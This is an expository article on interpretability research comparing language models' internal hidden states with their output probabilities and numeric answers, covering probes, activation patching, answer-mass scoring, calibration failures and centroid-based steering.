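# How language models' internal representations of facts relate to the numbers they give as answers

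## What is being compared: internal states, output probabilities and number answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, then adds one of them to the text. The program computes a long series of intermediate results between receiving a question and giving an answer. Researchers with access to a model can record all of these results and study how they relate to the model's answer, including where the answer does not match them.

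Number answers suit this kind of study because the size of an error can be measured. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", to which Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly answers 1902. Suppose another model answers 1900. It may have no information about Popper's birth year, in which case 1900 is a guess. But its internal state may also contain a good estimate, from which a simple formula would recover 1902 or a year close to it, even though the model writes 1900. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the model's internal state after the question, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers (its output preference), and the number it finally writes.

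### From a question to a number

The model first splits the prompt, the text it receives, into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one version of Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 2 13B, the list has 5,120 entries.

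These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one position after one layer is an internal state, also called a hidden state. Researchers also use the term "residual stream", because each layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum on.

A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the result to the state. Later positions are out of reach. In the Popper question, attention is how information tied to the name can get to the end of the sentence. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a learned matrix, applies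 a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second learned matrix and adds the outcome to the state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a reading of this block as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies a stored vector for each pattern it detects. If x is the state that enters a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer computes:

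m = x + Attention(x and the states at earlier positions)

new state = m + MLP(m)

The state at the last position of the prompt matters most for the answer. It is the only state that can draw on the whole prompt and, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, the only one from which the model can produce the next token. A birth year can therefore be present at one position and missing at another. For example, Heinzerling and Inui read the state at the last token of the person's name, but information there must still reach the end of the prompt before it can affect the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes the same point about prompts that present a text and then ask about it, where information from the text reaches the answer only through the positions after the text.

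The output step turns the final state at that last position into probabilities. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give the calculation. Every token v in the vocabulary has its own learned vector w(v), its readout row. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the state h with that row, so one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

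score(v) = h · w(v)

probability(v) = exp(score(v)) / sum of exp(score(u)) over all tokens u

As a made-up example, suppose the state h has only two entries, (2, 1), and each year is a single token. If the row for 1902 is (3, −1), its score is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If the row for 1900 is (1, 2), its score is 4. With no other candidates, 1902 gets a probability of 0.73 and 1900 gets 0.27. The program then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

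### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property from internal states. To build one for birth years, they would record the model's internal states on questions about many people, fit a formula that predicts each person's birth year from the state, and test it on people they had left out. Information is available, in He and colleagues' terms, once a linear probe can recover it, and natively expressed once the model's own output step prefers the correct answer. But a probe can succeed even if the state doesn't contain the property. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that a probe with access to the two numbers in a sum learns to add them itself. Similarly, a birth-year probe could learn that philosophers of science tend to belong to recent centuries, and produce a passable estimate from a state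 that contains the profession but no year.

The logit lens needs no training of this kind. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which tokens that state would favour. The results are ordinary tokens, so they are easy to read but also easy to overinterpret. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

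An intervention changes an internal state or a component during a run to see whether the answer changes. The most common form is activation patching, in which researchers copy a state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on each prompt, then run the Colosseum prompt again with one state replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now continues with "Paris", the copied state was sufficient, in that context, to produce the other answer. To study numbers, Heinzerling and Inui push the state by varying amounts along a direction associated with birth year and check whether the year in the output rises and falls with the push. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patch may create a state that the model would never reach by itself. It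 also warns that several parts of a model may do the same job, so changing one can have little effect even if it normally contributes.

### Why a readable property may go unused

An internal state has thousands of entries, and a probe can be trained to find whichever combination of them best predicts a property. The output step scores each token using a row of weights that is fixed after training. A pattern in the state that these rows do not pick up makes no difference to the scores, even if a probe can detect it clearly. The layers in between also have fixed weights and may not pick up the pattern either. A property may also be present as a by-product of some other computation. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies a task where this could happen. At a closing bracket, both the depth of nesting and the identity of the most recent unclosed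 bracket have definite values, but only the latter determines which kind of bracket is required, so a model could represent the depth without needing it.

Heinzerling and Inui turn to interventions because "representation is not a sufficient criterion for computation". A good probe score establishes at most decodability, meaning that a probe can read the property from the state. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cites surveys that distinguish decodability from selectivity (the probe is reading the state rather than exploiting its own capacity to fit almost anything) and from causal relevance (the property affects what the model does). A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a state can influence the output by passing on an intermediate signal even where a probe recovers little of the property, according to *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025).

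### What is different about numbers

If the correct answer is a person's name, one wrong name is usually as wrong as another. Numbers have an order, so 1903 is a much better answer to the Popper question than 1750. The usual training procedure ignores this order because it penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) points out that this rewards only exact matches and treats all wrong numbers equally. For example, when the right token is 2, the penalty is the same for a 1 as for a 9 (*From Pixels to Feelings*, 2025). If a model still spreads its probability over neighbouring years, it has learned the order from patterns in its training text.

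Numbers may also take several tokens, and models differ in how they split them. Models such as Llama 3 write 578 as one token, while models such as Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 write 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, 2026). In newer Llama models and recent open GPT models, a single token holds at most three digits, so a four-digit year needs more than one (*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026). According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 1902 becomes 190 followed by 2.

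How a model splits numbers into tokens affects what a probe can find in the state at the last prompt position. To give a birth year between 1900 and 1909, a model with three-digit tokens only has to produce 190 from that state. It produces the final digit in the next run, when 190 is already part of its input. A model that writes single digits only has to produce a 1, which is the correct first digit for everyone born between 1000 and 1999. Baeumel and colleagues propose a "minimal computation hypothesis" that models compute what the current token requires and are under no direct pressure to compute more. To the extent that this holds for remembered facts as well as sums, a probe at the last prompt position may be testing for a complete year before the model has computed one.

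Right and wrong answers also share digits. With three-digit tokens, every year from 1900 to 1909 begins with the token 190, so the probability of that token doesn't show which of the ten years the model prefers. But 1899 and 1900 are only one year apart and begin with different tokens. A method that confuses shared digits with closeness in value will misjudge both which answer the model prefers and how large its error is.

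Finally, some numbers are far more common than others. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) counted more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, against 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. Small numbers are the most common, and years become more frequent as they approach 1994, when the collection was complete. *Numbers in Context* (Woodin and Winter, 2024) found that years make up most numbers between 1,000 and 10,000 in American English. Names vary in frequency too, but a famous name is seldom a plausible answer to an unrelated question, whereas 100 is a possible answer to almost any question that starts with "how many". A model trained to predict text probably learns these frequencies, and they may raise the probability it gives to common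 numbers regardless of the question.

### How a wrong year can come about

There are four broad explanations for why a model answers 1900 when the correct year is 1902. The two-entry state above helps distinguish them if we suppose that its first entry carries the information about the year.

If the value is absent, the first entry is the same no matter who the question is about. No probe can then recover the year from that entry, and the answer has to come from something else, such as how common a number is.

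The internal state may encode the value only imprecisely. For example, it might place Popper's birth near the start of the twentieth century without separating 1902 from 1900. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* suggests that internal states similarly hold partial, noisy information about sums, which a probe learns to refine but the model's output step may fail to decode.

The value may be misread at the output. If the state stays at (2, 1) but the row for 1902 is (2, −1), the score for 1902 drops from 5 to 3, and 1900 now has the highest score, 4. Laubrock describes the process as two lenses in series, one that encodes information into the internal state and one that reads it out into an answer. In this example, the fault is in the second lens. When a year takes two tokens, the misreading can also affect only the second token, giving a correct 190 and then a wrong last digit.

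A pull may also outweigh the value. A pull is an influence that raises the probability of a particular number whether or not it is the right answer. Suppose some component adds (0, 1) to the original state, making it (2, 2). The score of 1902 falls to 4 and that of 1900 rises to 6. The first entry is still 2, so a probe that relies on it would still return 1902. The pull may come from training, as a default number that the model tends to give without any support from the question. It may also come from an anchor, a number in the prompt that is irrelevant to the question but shifts the answer. Imprecision makes a pull more likely to change the answer, because a one-point lead is easier to overcome than a five-point lead.

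Misreading and pull can produce the same wrong answer, but they produce different patterns across many questions. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, draw the distinction for yes-or-no judgments. In miscalibration, as they call it, an offset pushes every case toward the same answer, but the scores still rank the cases correctly. In misalignment, the internal state contains the information, but the output step fails to use it. A constant pull toward 1900 would act like the offset. The score for 1902, relative to the score for 1900, would still be higher for people born in 1902 than for people born in 1900, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score for 1900 could correct the answers. No fixed correction helps when the scores don't track the truth. The distinction is less clear for anchors, because their pull changes with the prompt.

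A probe can be right when the model is wrong even if the output step has kept the value. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose a state contains a label Z that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The output step gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1, and a probe on the state is right every time this happens. But Z can still be read perfectly from the score of answer 1. To show that the output step has lost information, a probe on the state would have to beat a second probe that uses only the model's scores.

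## Measuring which answer a model prefers

One written answer shows little about a model's preferences among possible answers. A model that writes 1900 as Popper's birth year may have given 1902 almost as much probability, or almost none. Relating answers to internal states therefore requires measuring how strongly the model favours each possible answer.

### Answer mass and log-odds

Many different strings of tokens can give the same answer. "1902", "He was born in 1902" and "nineteen hundred and two" all amount to 1902. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, group all continuations that give the same answer and add up their probabilities. The total is the answer mass:

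m(a) = sum of P(y | question) over all continuations y that give answer a

Here P(y | question) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the tokens before it. To compare two answers, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of their masses, which gives the log-odds in nats:

log-odds(a, b) = log( m(a) / m(b) )

A value of zero means a tie, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. When one prompt asked for an integer from 1 to 30, 17 had a share of 0.596 and 15 had 0.404, so the log-odds were 0.39 nat. Across eighteen prompts of this kind, the median gap between the same two numbers was 19.8 nats, a ratio of almost 400 million to one. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, could write 17 whether the gap was small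 or large.

Log-odds are also convenient for studying pulls. When two answers are single tokens, adding 1 to the logit of one changes their log-odds by exactly 1 nat, whatever the starting logits, while the change in probability depends on those logits.

### Counting sampled replies

The most direct way to estimate answer mass is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. If N(a) of K replies give the answer a, the estimate is N(a) / K. This is the right procedure when the model writes free text or reasons before it answers, because so many chains of reasoning lead to the same number that adding up all their probabilities is infeasible. Yu and colleagues drew 64 replies per question for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

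Token probabilities at the end of the reasoning don't reliably measure which answer a model prefers overall. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasoning may already have reached an answer, in which case the probabilities only show what the model prefers given that particular reasoning.

Counting replies is imprecise for rare answers. With 100 replies, the estimate for an answer with a probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, which is often good enough. An answer with a probability of 0.001 will be absent from about nine out of ten sets of 100 replies, and its log-odds against any other answer can't be calculated from those counts. The counts also depend on decoding settings such as the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw.

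### Scoring a list of candidates

If the plausible answers are short and can be listed, researchers can compute the probability of each one without drawing samples. They append each candidate to the prompt, run the model once for each candidate, and multiply the probabilities of the candidate's tokens. The result has no sampling error, so the method suits comparisons with answers that the model rarely writes. For example, it can show whether the probability of 1902 is rising relative to that of 1900 long before the model ever writes 1902.

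The result depends on which spellings of the number are included. In many models, "17" with a space in front is a different token from "17" without one. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, adds the probabilities of both, and warns that using only one gives a plausible but wrong result with no sign of an error. Even the sum is a lower bound on the answer mass, because it leaves out unusual ways to split the number into tokens, such as "1" followed by "7" in a model that has a single token for "17".

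The product of token probabilities shrinks with every token, so some researchers average the log-probabilities per token instead. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, do this when they compare city names. Averaging can change which candidate ranks higher. Suppose one candidate has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has a single token with probability 0.4. The model writes the longer one with probability 0.25, so the shorter one is more likely, but the longer one ranks higher after averaging because the averages correspond to per-token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The averaged score can be used to rank candidates, but it no longer estimates how often the model would write them.

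### Option labels and the order of the options

Another way to handle long answers is to print them in the prompt as options A, B, C and so on, and read the logits of the letters. Write z(i) for the logit of the letter that stands for answer i. Yu and colleagues prove that, among the listed answers,

m(i) = exp(z(i)) / sum of exp(z(j)) over the listed options

log( m(i) / m(j) ) = z(i) − z(j)

Softmax divides exp(z) by the same sum for every token in the vocabulary, so of two letters, the one with the higher logit also has the higher probability. Once the model has written B, every possible continuation counts as answer B. The probabilities of those continuations, given B, add up to one, so the total probability of answer B equals the probability of the letter B. The letter with the higher logit therefore always belongs to the answer with the higher total probability, however many tokens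 the answer itself contains.

This holds because the procedure counts any reply that starts with B as B, even if the text after it contradicts this, and ignores any probability the model gives to replies that start with something other than a listed letter. That probability can be large. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, a version of Gemma 2 ranked the correct letter above the wrong one on all 192 questions, but only 109 of its freely written replies were valid and correct. When the answer is a factual number, the printed options could also act as anchors. Option labels are best used when the answers are too long to score directly or the question is already multiple choice.

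Models also tend to favour certain positions in a list. To remove this effect, Yu and colleagues present the options in different orders and average each answer's logit. They assume that the logit is a sum of three terms:

z(i) = log m(i) + c + b(position of i)

The term c is the same for all options in a given order, and b depends only on position. If every answer occupies every position equally often, b adds the same amount to each answer's average and cancels when the averages are compared. Suppose the model prefers 1902 to 1900 by 0.5 nat, and the top position adds 2 nats more than the bottom one. The measured log-odds of 1902 over 1900 are 2.5 with 1902 on top and −1.5 with 1900 on top. Their average is 0.5, which matches the model's preference.

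The assumption fails if the position effect depends on the answer. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, found such a case by asking models to complete sentences about drawing coloured marbles. When purple came before white in the prompt, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 test problems, regardless of how many marbles of each colour there were. When white came first, it tended to choose the more numerous colour. Balancing the orders may not cancel such an effect. Yu and colleagues show that if the leftover distortion is at most ε for each answer, the log-odds are off by at most 2ε, so a gap larger than 2ε keeps its direction. They do not estimate ε for real models.

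The result also depends on which quantity is averaged. In the example with the two years, the probabilities of 1902 in the two orders are 0.92 and 0.18. Their mean is 0.55, whereas the average log-odds of 0.5 correspond to a probability of 0.62. With two options, the mean probability still identifies the preferred answer, but it understates how strongly the model prefers it. Tian and Rizoiu report a larger discrepancy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, where they compared a model trained on false statements with one trained on true statements. When they averaged accuracy over rotated options, the model trained on false statements scored 0.5 percentage points higher. When they averaged the log-probabilities before choosing an answer, it scored 2.5 points lower.

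### Scoring numbers digit by digit

For numbers in a known range, candidate scoring can cover every possible answer. Huang and Liu use this rule:

w(n) = P(the digits of n, then something other than a digit | prompt, start of the reply)

q(n) = w(n) / sum of w(k) over all k in the allowed range

If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, w for 17 is the probability of 1, times the probability of 7 after 1, times the probability that no further digit follows. Without the last factor, the score for the answer 1 would include the probability of replying 17, which also begins with 1.

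Huang and Liu's rule leaves out number words such as "seventeen", alternative spellings and signs. A decimal point counts as a non-digit, so a reply of "17.5" adds to the score for 17. Ansari's stricter rule requires the reply to stop after the number, with either an end marker or a new line. It excludes "17.5", but also "17 is my choice", which Huang and Liu's rule would accept. Scores from the two rules are therefore not interchangeable.

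Dividing by the total over the range hides how often the model gives a number at all. Ansari reports this total separately. In one test of the smallest Qwen3 model, with a range of 1 to 30, the calculated total was 0.150, and the proportion of valid numbers in 5,000 sampled replies was 0.144. The favourite, 15, had a share of 0.579 by calculation and 0.587 in the sample. The calculation was accurate, but the share describes only about 15% of the model's replies. With Qwen3's default settings, the model starts its reply with a reasoning marker, which lowers the total to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Ansari turned reasoning off and did not analyse a model's own distribution when the total was below 0.10.

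Researchers often supply the start of the reply so that a number comes next. Otherwise, a model asked when Popper was born may begin with "Karl Popper was born on 28 July", where the first digits give the day rather than the year. Huang and Liu use the model's own opening words in some experiments and the fixed prefix "The number is" in others, and note that changing the prefix can change the result. With a fixed prefix, researchers measure the preference after one opening, whereas the full answer mass would weight all openings by their probability. A fixed prefix may also fail to elicit a number. In Ansari's tests with numbers up to 30, an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model gave 17 a probability of 1.000 after the prefix "Answer: ", but Mistral 7B Instruct gave all valid numbers together a probability of less than 0.0001 after the same prefix.

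Digit-by-digit scoring can also reveal that the model prefers a number it does not write. Suppose that a model gives the first digit 1 a probability of 0.6 and the first digit 2 a probability of 0.4. After 1, the digit 7 has 0.5 and five other digits have 0.1 each. After 2, the digit 3 has 0.9 and one other digit has 0.1. All numbers end after two digits. Then:

P(17) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

P(23) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

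Greedy decoding picks 1 as the first digit, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then picks 7. It therefore writes 17, although the log-probability of 23 is 0.18 nat higher. The first digit is more likely to be 1 because the probability of 1 is the sum of the probabilities of six numbers, each less likely than 23.

Sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, would produce 23 more often than 17. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each digit and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 17 a probability of 0.58 and 23 a probability of 0.30. Ansari explains that one has to apply the new temperature at every step, not to the probabilities of the finished numbers. A researcher who samples at a low temperature may therefore find a different preferred answer from one who scores the same model at temperature 1.

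### Where scores and written replies disagree

Tian and Rizoiu directly compared scores with written replies, using models they had trained on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The training texts contained 128 false statements for each of twelve countries. They then asked the models for each country's capital, recorded the greedy reply, and scored the true and false capitals as candidates on the same prompt.

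Llama 3.1 8B gave a false capital as its answer 17 times, and in ten of these cases the true capital had the higher score. Gemma 2 9B also gave a false capital five times when the true one scored higher, and a small Qwen2.5 model did so once. In these runs, no model gave the true capital when the false one scored higher.

Part of the reason may be that the score compares only two strings at a fixed position, while the model can begin its reply with something else. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu tested models trained only on true statements. The true capital outscored the false one in 64 of 66 comparisons, but only 15 of the written replies began with the true capital, and 39 began with a statement about another country. The per-token averaging described above could also contribute.

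The one-way pattern is based on a single training run per model and on twelve facts that the researchers deliberately corrupted, so it may not hold for ordinary errors. The number of false replies also depends on the prompt and the counting rule. When Llama was asked to name the city, one of its twelve replies consisted of just the false capital. After seeing the replies, the researchers added a looser rule that also accepted full sentences, and six replies met it. When Llama was asked for a sentence, the count was eleven.

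### Output probabilities and stated chances

An answer mass of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the model believes the answer is 90% likely to be right. Lovering and colleagues tested a simpler case, in which the prompt determines the correct chances. In one prompt, someone draws a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red ones, and the model has to complete the sentence with the colour. Red should get about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

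The full test had about 200,000 such problems and twelve models. The instruction-tuned versions were explicitly told to match the numbers. On the marble problems, the models' average distance from the correct probabilities (zero is perfect) ranged from 0.30 to 0.55. Random probabilities scored 0.27, and a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour scored 0.15. Some models favoured whichever colour came first, or whichever came second, which can't be explained as a sensible answer to the slightly different question of which colour is likelier. Instruction tuning made most models more likely to name one of the valid options, but also concentrated the probability too heavily on one of them.

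Newer models still have the problem. Kensho's follow-up, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), tested each model on 10,000 new examples. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the colour listed first. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who targeted it would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose evenly.

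A model that fails in this way may still have the correct probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) finds that models that collapse to one output when sampled can accurately describe the right distribution in a single reply. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) finds that the error is in the output probabilities themselves. When told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, a small Qwen2.5 model assigned heads a probability of 0.678. The model could usually name the distribution and its parameters correctly. Even using the right answer to choose the best temperature for each problem removed only 19% of the error on new types of distribution.

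Additional training works better. Arabi and colleagues rewarded the model for outcomes it had produced too rarely and penalised those it had produced too often, which lowered the probability of heads to 0.041, still eight times too high. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models to draw numbers from stated distributions. The training cut the error on unfamiliar distributions by a median factor of two to four, but some of the models became worse at arithmetic.

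## Predicting the answer from the state a question produces

Once a model's answers are scored, researchers can check whether questions that lead to the same answer also produce similar internal states. If they do, a state's position predicts the answer before the model writes anything. Rana (2026) tested this in *The Shape of Wisdom* on four open models, using many questions that share a few answers.

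### Answer centroids

The questions cover 2,256 facts from Wikidata, a public database, with 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. The same country can be the answer to a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin. For example, when asked "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?", Llama 3.1 8B answers Argentina. Rana asked each question in up to three wordings and recorded the state at the last position of the prompt after every layer.

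The answer centroid is the average state of all questions to which the model gave the same answer:

c(a) = average of h(q) over all training questions q that the model answered with a

Here h(q) is the state of question q at one layer, so every answer has a separate centroid at every layer. Rana grouped questions by the model's greedy reply, whether or not it was correct, so a question the model wrongly answers with "Chile" counts towards the centroid of Chile. Rana did not measure answer mass, so a question on which Argentina was barely more probable than Chile has the same weight as one on which it was much more probable.

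Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the subjects and tested them on questions about the other half. For each test question, the method finds the nearest centroid among answers of the same kind, such as the 24 countries. Readability is the share of test questions for which that centroid's answer matches the one the model gave. Random guessing would score 4% for countries and 10% for sports.

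Before measuring distances, Rana rescaled the states, because a few of their dimensions have much larger values than the rest and would otherwise determine which centroid is nearest. Suppose, for example, that the first entry of a state varies for reasons unrelated to the answer, with a standard deviation of 50, while the second is about 1 when the model answers Argentina and about −1 when it answers Chile. The centroids are (−10, 1) for Argentina and (10, −1) for Chile. A question with the state (40, 1) is 50 units from Argentina and only about 30 from Chile, even though its second entry matches Argentina's exactly. After dividing the first entry by 50, the distances are 1.0 and 2.1, and Argentina is nearer. Rana used a procedure called whitening, which rescales the states in this way along the 128 directions in which the training states vary most and drops the rest.

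### The jump in readability

In all four models, readability is low in the early layers and then rises sharply at a single layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rises from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. Rana calls this layer the onset layer and defines it as the first layer where readability reaches the midpoint between chance and its highest value. Rana used only training questions to locate it.

| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at onset | Highest readability |
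|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 26 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 10 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

Two controls estimate the readability a method could achieve without information from the model. In the first, Rana paired each question with the answer to a different, randomly chosen fact of the same kind, which gave a readability of 6–8%. In the second, Rana replaced the state with a vector computed from the spelling of the question. This gave 11–18%, because a name that looks Japanese, for example, makes some countries more likely than others.

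Readability is already above both controls before the jump. The model may encode information about a name, such as its likely region, before it retrieves the fact. The spelling control doesn't capture such information, so the early signal is weak evidence that the model has the answer.

The jump could also be an artefact of the whitening, which Rana fitted separately at every layer. To check, Rana measured how far apart the centroids are in the original states, relative to how widely questions scatter around their own centroid:

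tightness = average squared distance of centroids from their common centre / average squared distance of questions from their own centroid

Tightness rises 16- to 25-fold between its lowest and highest values. On a logarithmic scale, the steps into and out of the onset layer account for 16–32% of the rise, whereas two steps would account for 5–13% if the rise were even. Tightness then keeps rising more slowly for about ten layers. The onset is therefore visible without whitening, but the states keep gathering around their centroids well after the answer becomes readable.

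### What the centroids have in common

Questions that share an answer often share other things, such as a topic, a wording and the first word of the reply. Rana tested these separately, at 90% of each network's depth. Centroids built from one type of question, such as citizenship, still identified the answers to other types of question in 91% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 94% for the standard centroids. Centroids built from plainly worded questions worked just as well on casual rewordings.

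It is harder to rule out that the centroids represent the output word. Rana removed from every state the directions that match the readout rows of all the answer names, then rebuilt the centroids. Readability in Llama stayed at 94%, so the centroid is more than the direction that directly raises the score of "Argentina". But the state could still encode "Argentina" as the word to be written, in some other form that later layers would translate into that direction. Rana's tests can't distinguish this from a representation of the country itself.

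Another check used questions on which two models disagreed. At the onset layer, each model's state was closer to the centroid of its own answer than to the centroid of the other model's answer in 66–88% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Centroids that group questions by their correct answer identified that answer in 61–75% of test questions, whereas the standard centroids identified the answer the model gave in 86–94%. A state near the centroid of Argentina therefore mainly predicts that the model will say Argentina, even if that answer is wrong.

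### Moving a state to another centroid

To find out whether the position of a state affects the answer, Rana moved the states of questions that the model had answered wrongly. The intervention adds the difference between two centroids at one layer:

new state = old state + c(right answer) − c(given answer)

If the model had wrongly answered Chile, this moves the state away from the Chile centroid and towards the Argentina centroid. The old state remains in the sum, so the new state keeps whatever else is specific to the question. The model then writes its reply as usual.

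At 90% of the models' depth, the move produced the right answer in 97% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, 94% in Qwen2.5 7B and 83% in Llama 3.2 1B. Random moves of the same length changed the reply in 14–34% of cases but produced the right answer in only 2–4%. When Rana moved the states towards a third, randomly chosen wrong answer, the models gave that answer in 82–95% of cases.

The success rate at 90% of depth is less informative than it looks, because the move may simply write the new answer into the state. The state at that depth is close to the output step, and the move is 42–49% as long as the state. The contrast with layers before the onset, where the moves corrected at most 1% of wrong answers, is stronger evidence.

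Centroids in early layers are closer together, so moves there are also smaller. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size before and after the onset. Full moves of 5–8% of the state's length corrected 0–1% of wrong answers just before the onset, while half moves of 6–8% corrected 4–16% at or just after it. In Llama 3.2 1B, Rana also enlarged the early moves. A move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the onset layer but at most 2% at earlier layers. Even a 44% move before the onset corrected at most 4%, the same as a random move of that size.

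One possible explanation is that attention brings the answer from earlier positions to the last position only at the onset, and the answer then overwrites anything added to the last position before that. Rana did not test this. If it is right, an early intervention would have to change the state at the position of the person's name instead.

### When the right answer comes second

The centroids also give some information about wrong answers. Rana calls a wrong answer a near miss if the model chooses the right option in at least three of four option orders when the same question is asked as multiple choice, and a gap otherwise. Near misses made up 60% of wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B, 54% in Qwen2.5 7B and 52% in Gemma 2 9B, but only 6% in the smallest model.

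In near misses, the right answer's centroid was usually the nearest or second nearest to the state at the onset layer. In gaps, its median rank was between 4 and 8. Rana used the AUC to measure how well this rank separates the two groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen near miss ranks better than a randomly chosen gap, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The centroid rank scored 0.75–0.82, while the model's confidence in its reply, measured by the average log-probability of the reply's tokens, scored 0.49–0.66.

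However, ranking the candidate answers by the probability of their first token scored 0.77–0.82, so the output contained about as much of this information as the state at the onset did. Such a near miss is consistent with the right answer being only slightly less probable at the output than the answer given, and gives little reason to think that the output step lost the right answer.

### What would have to change for numbers

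Rana did not test the result on numbers. The closest hint comes from sports, the only answers in the study that aren't names. The jump for sports was 7–19 percentage points, compared with 41–52 for countries, cities and languages. It could be smaller because of the kind of word, or because the study had at most ten sports as answers, all from one type of question.

Applying the method to birth years would require a different score. If the model answered 1902, readability scores a state nearest to the centroid of 1903 as wrong, the same as one nearest to the centroid of 1750. The average error in years would distinguish these cases, but it needs its own baseline. If the answers are spread evenly from 1900 to 1999, always predicting 1950 gives an average error of only 25 years. A spelling control would probably have an even smaller error, because first names go in and out of fashion.

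The centroids would also be harder to interpret. If a model answers 1900 whenever it has no information, its centroid for 1900 would mix states for people it associates with that year and people it has no information about. A state near that centroid could come from either. Averaging the states for correct and wrong answers separately would show how far apart the two groups are. Rare years may have no centroid, because Rana built one only for answers given to at least five training questions about at least three subjects.

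If a model splits 1902 into the tokens 190 and 2, it chooses the final digit at the position of the token 190, so researchers would need a second set of centroids from that position. To change 1900 into 1902, they would probably have to move the state there too.

Unlike countries, numbers have values in between, so the midpoint between the centroids for 1900 and 1904 could represent 1902, depending on how the model arranges the centroids. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied ordered answers using simple sums such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They grouped questions by correct answer, then averaged Llama 3.1 8B's internal states at layer 28 and its output probabilities within each group. In both spaces, the averages for ages lay in order along a curve.

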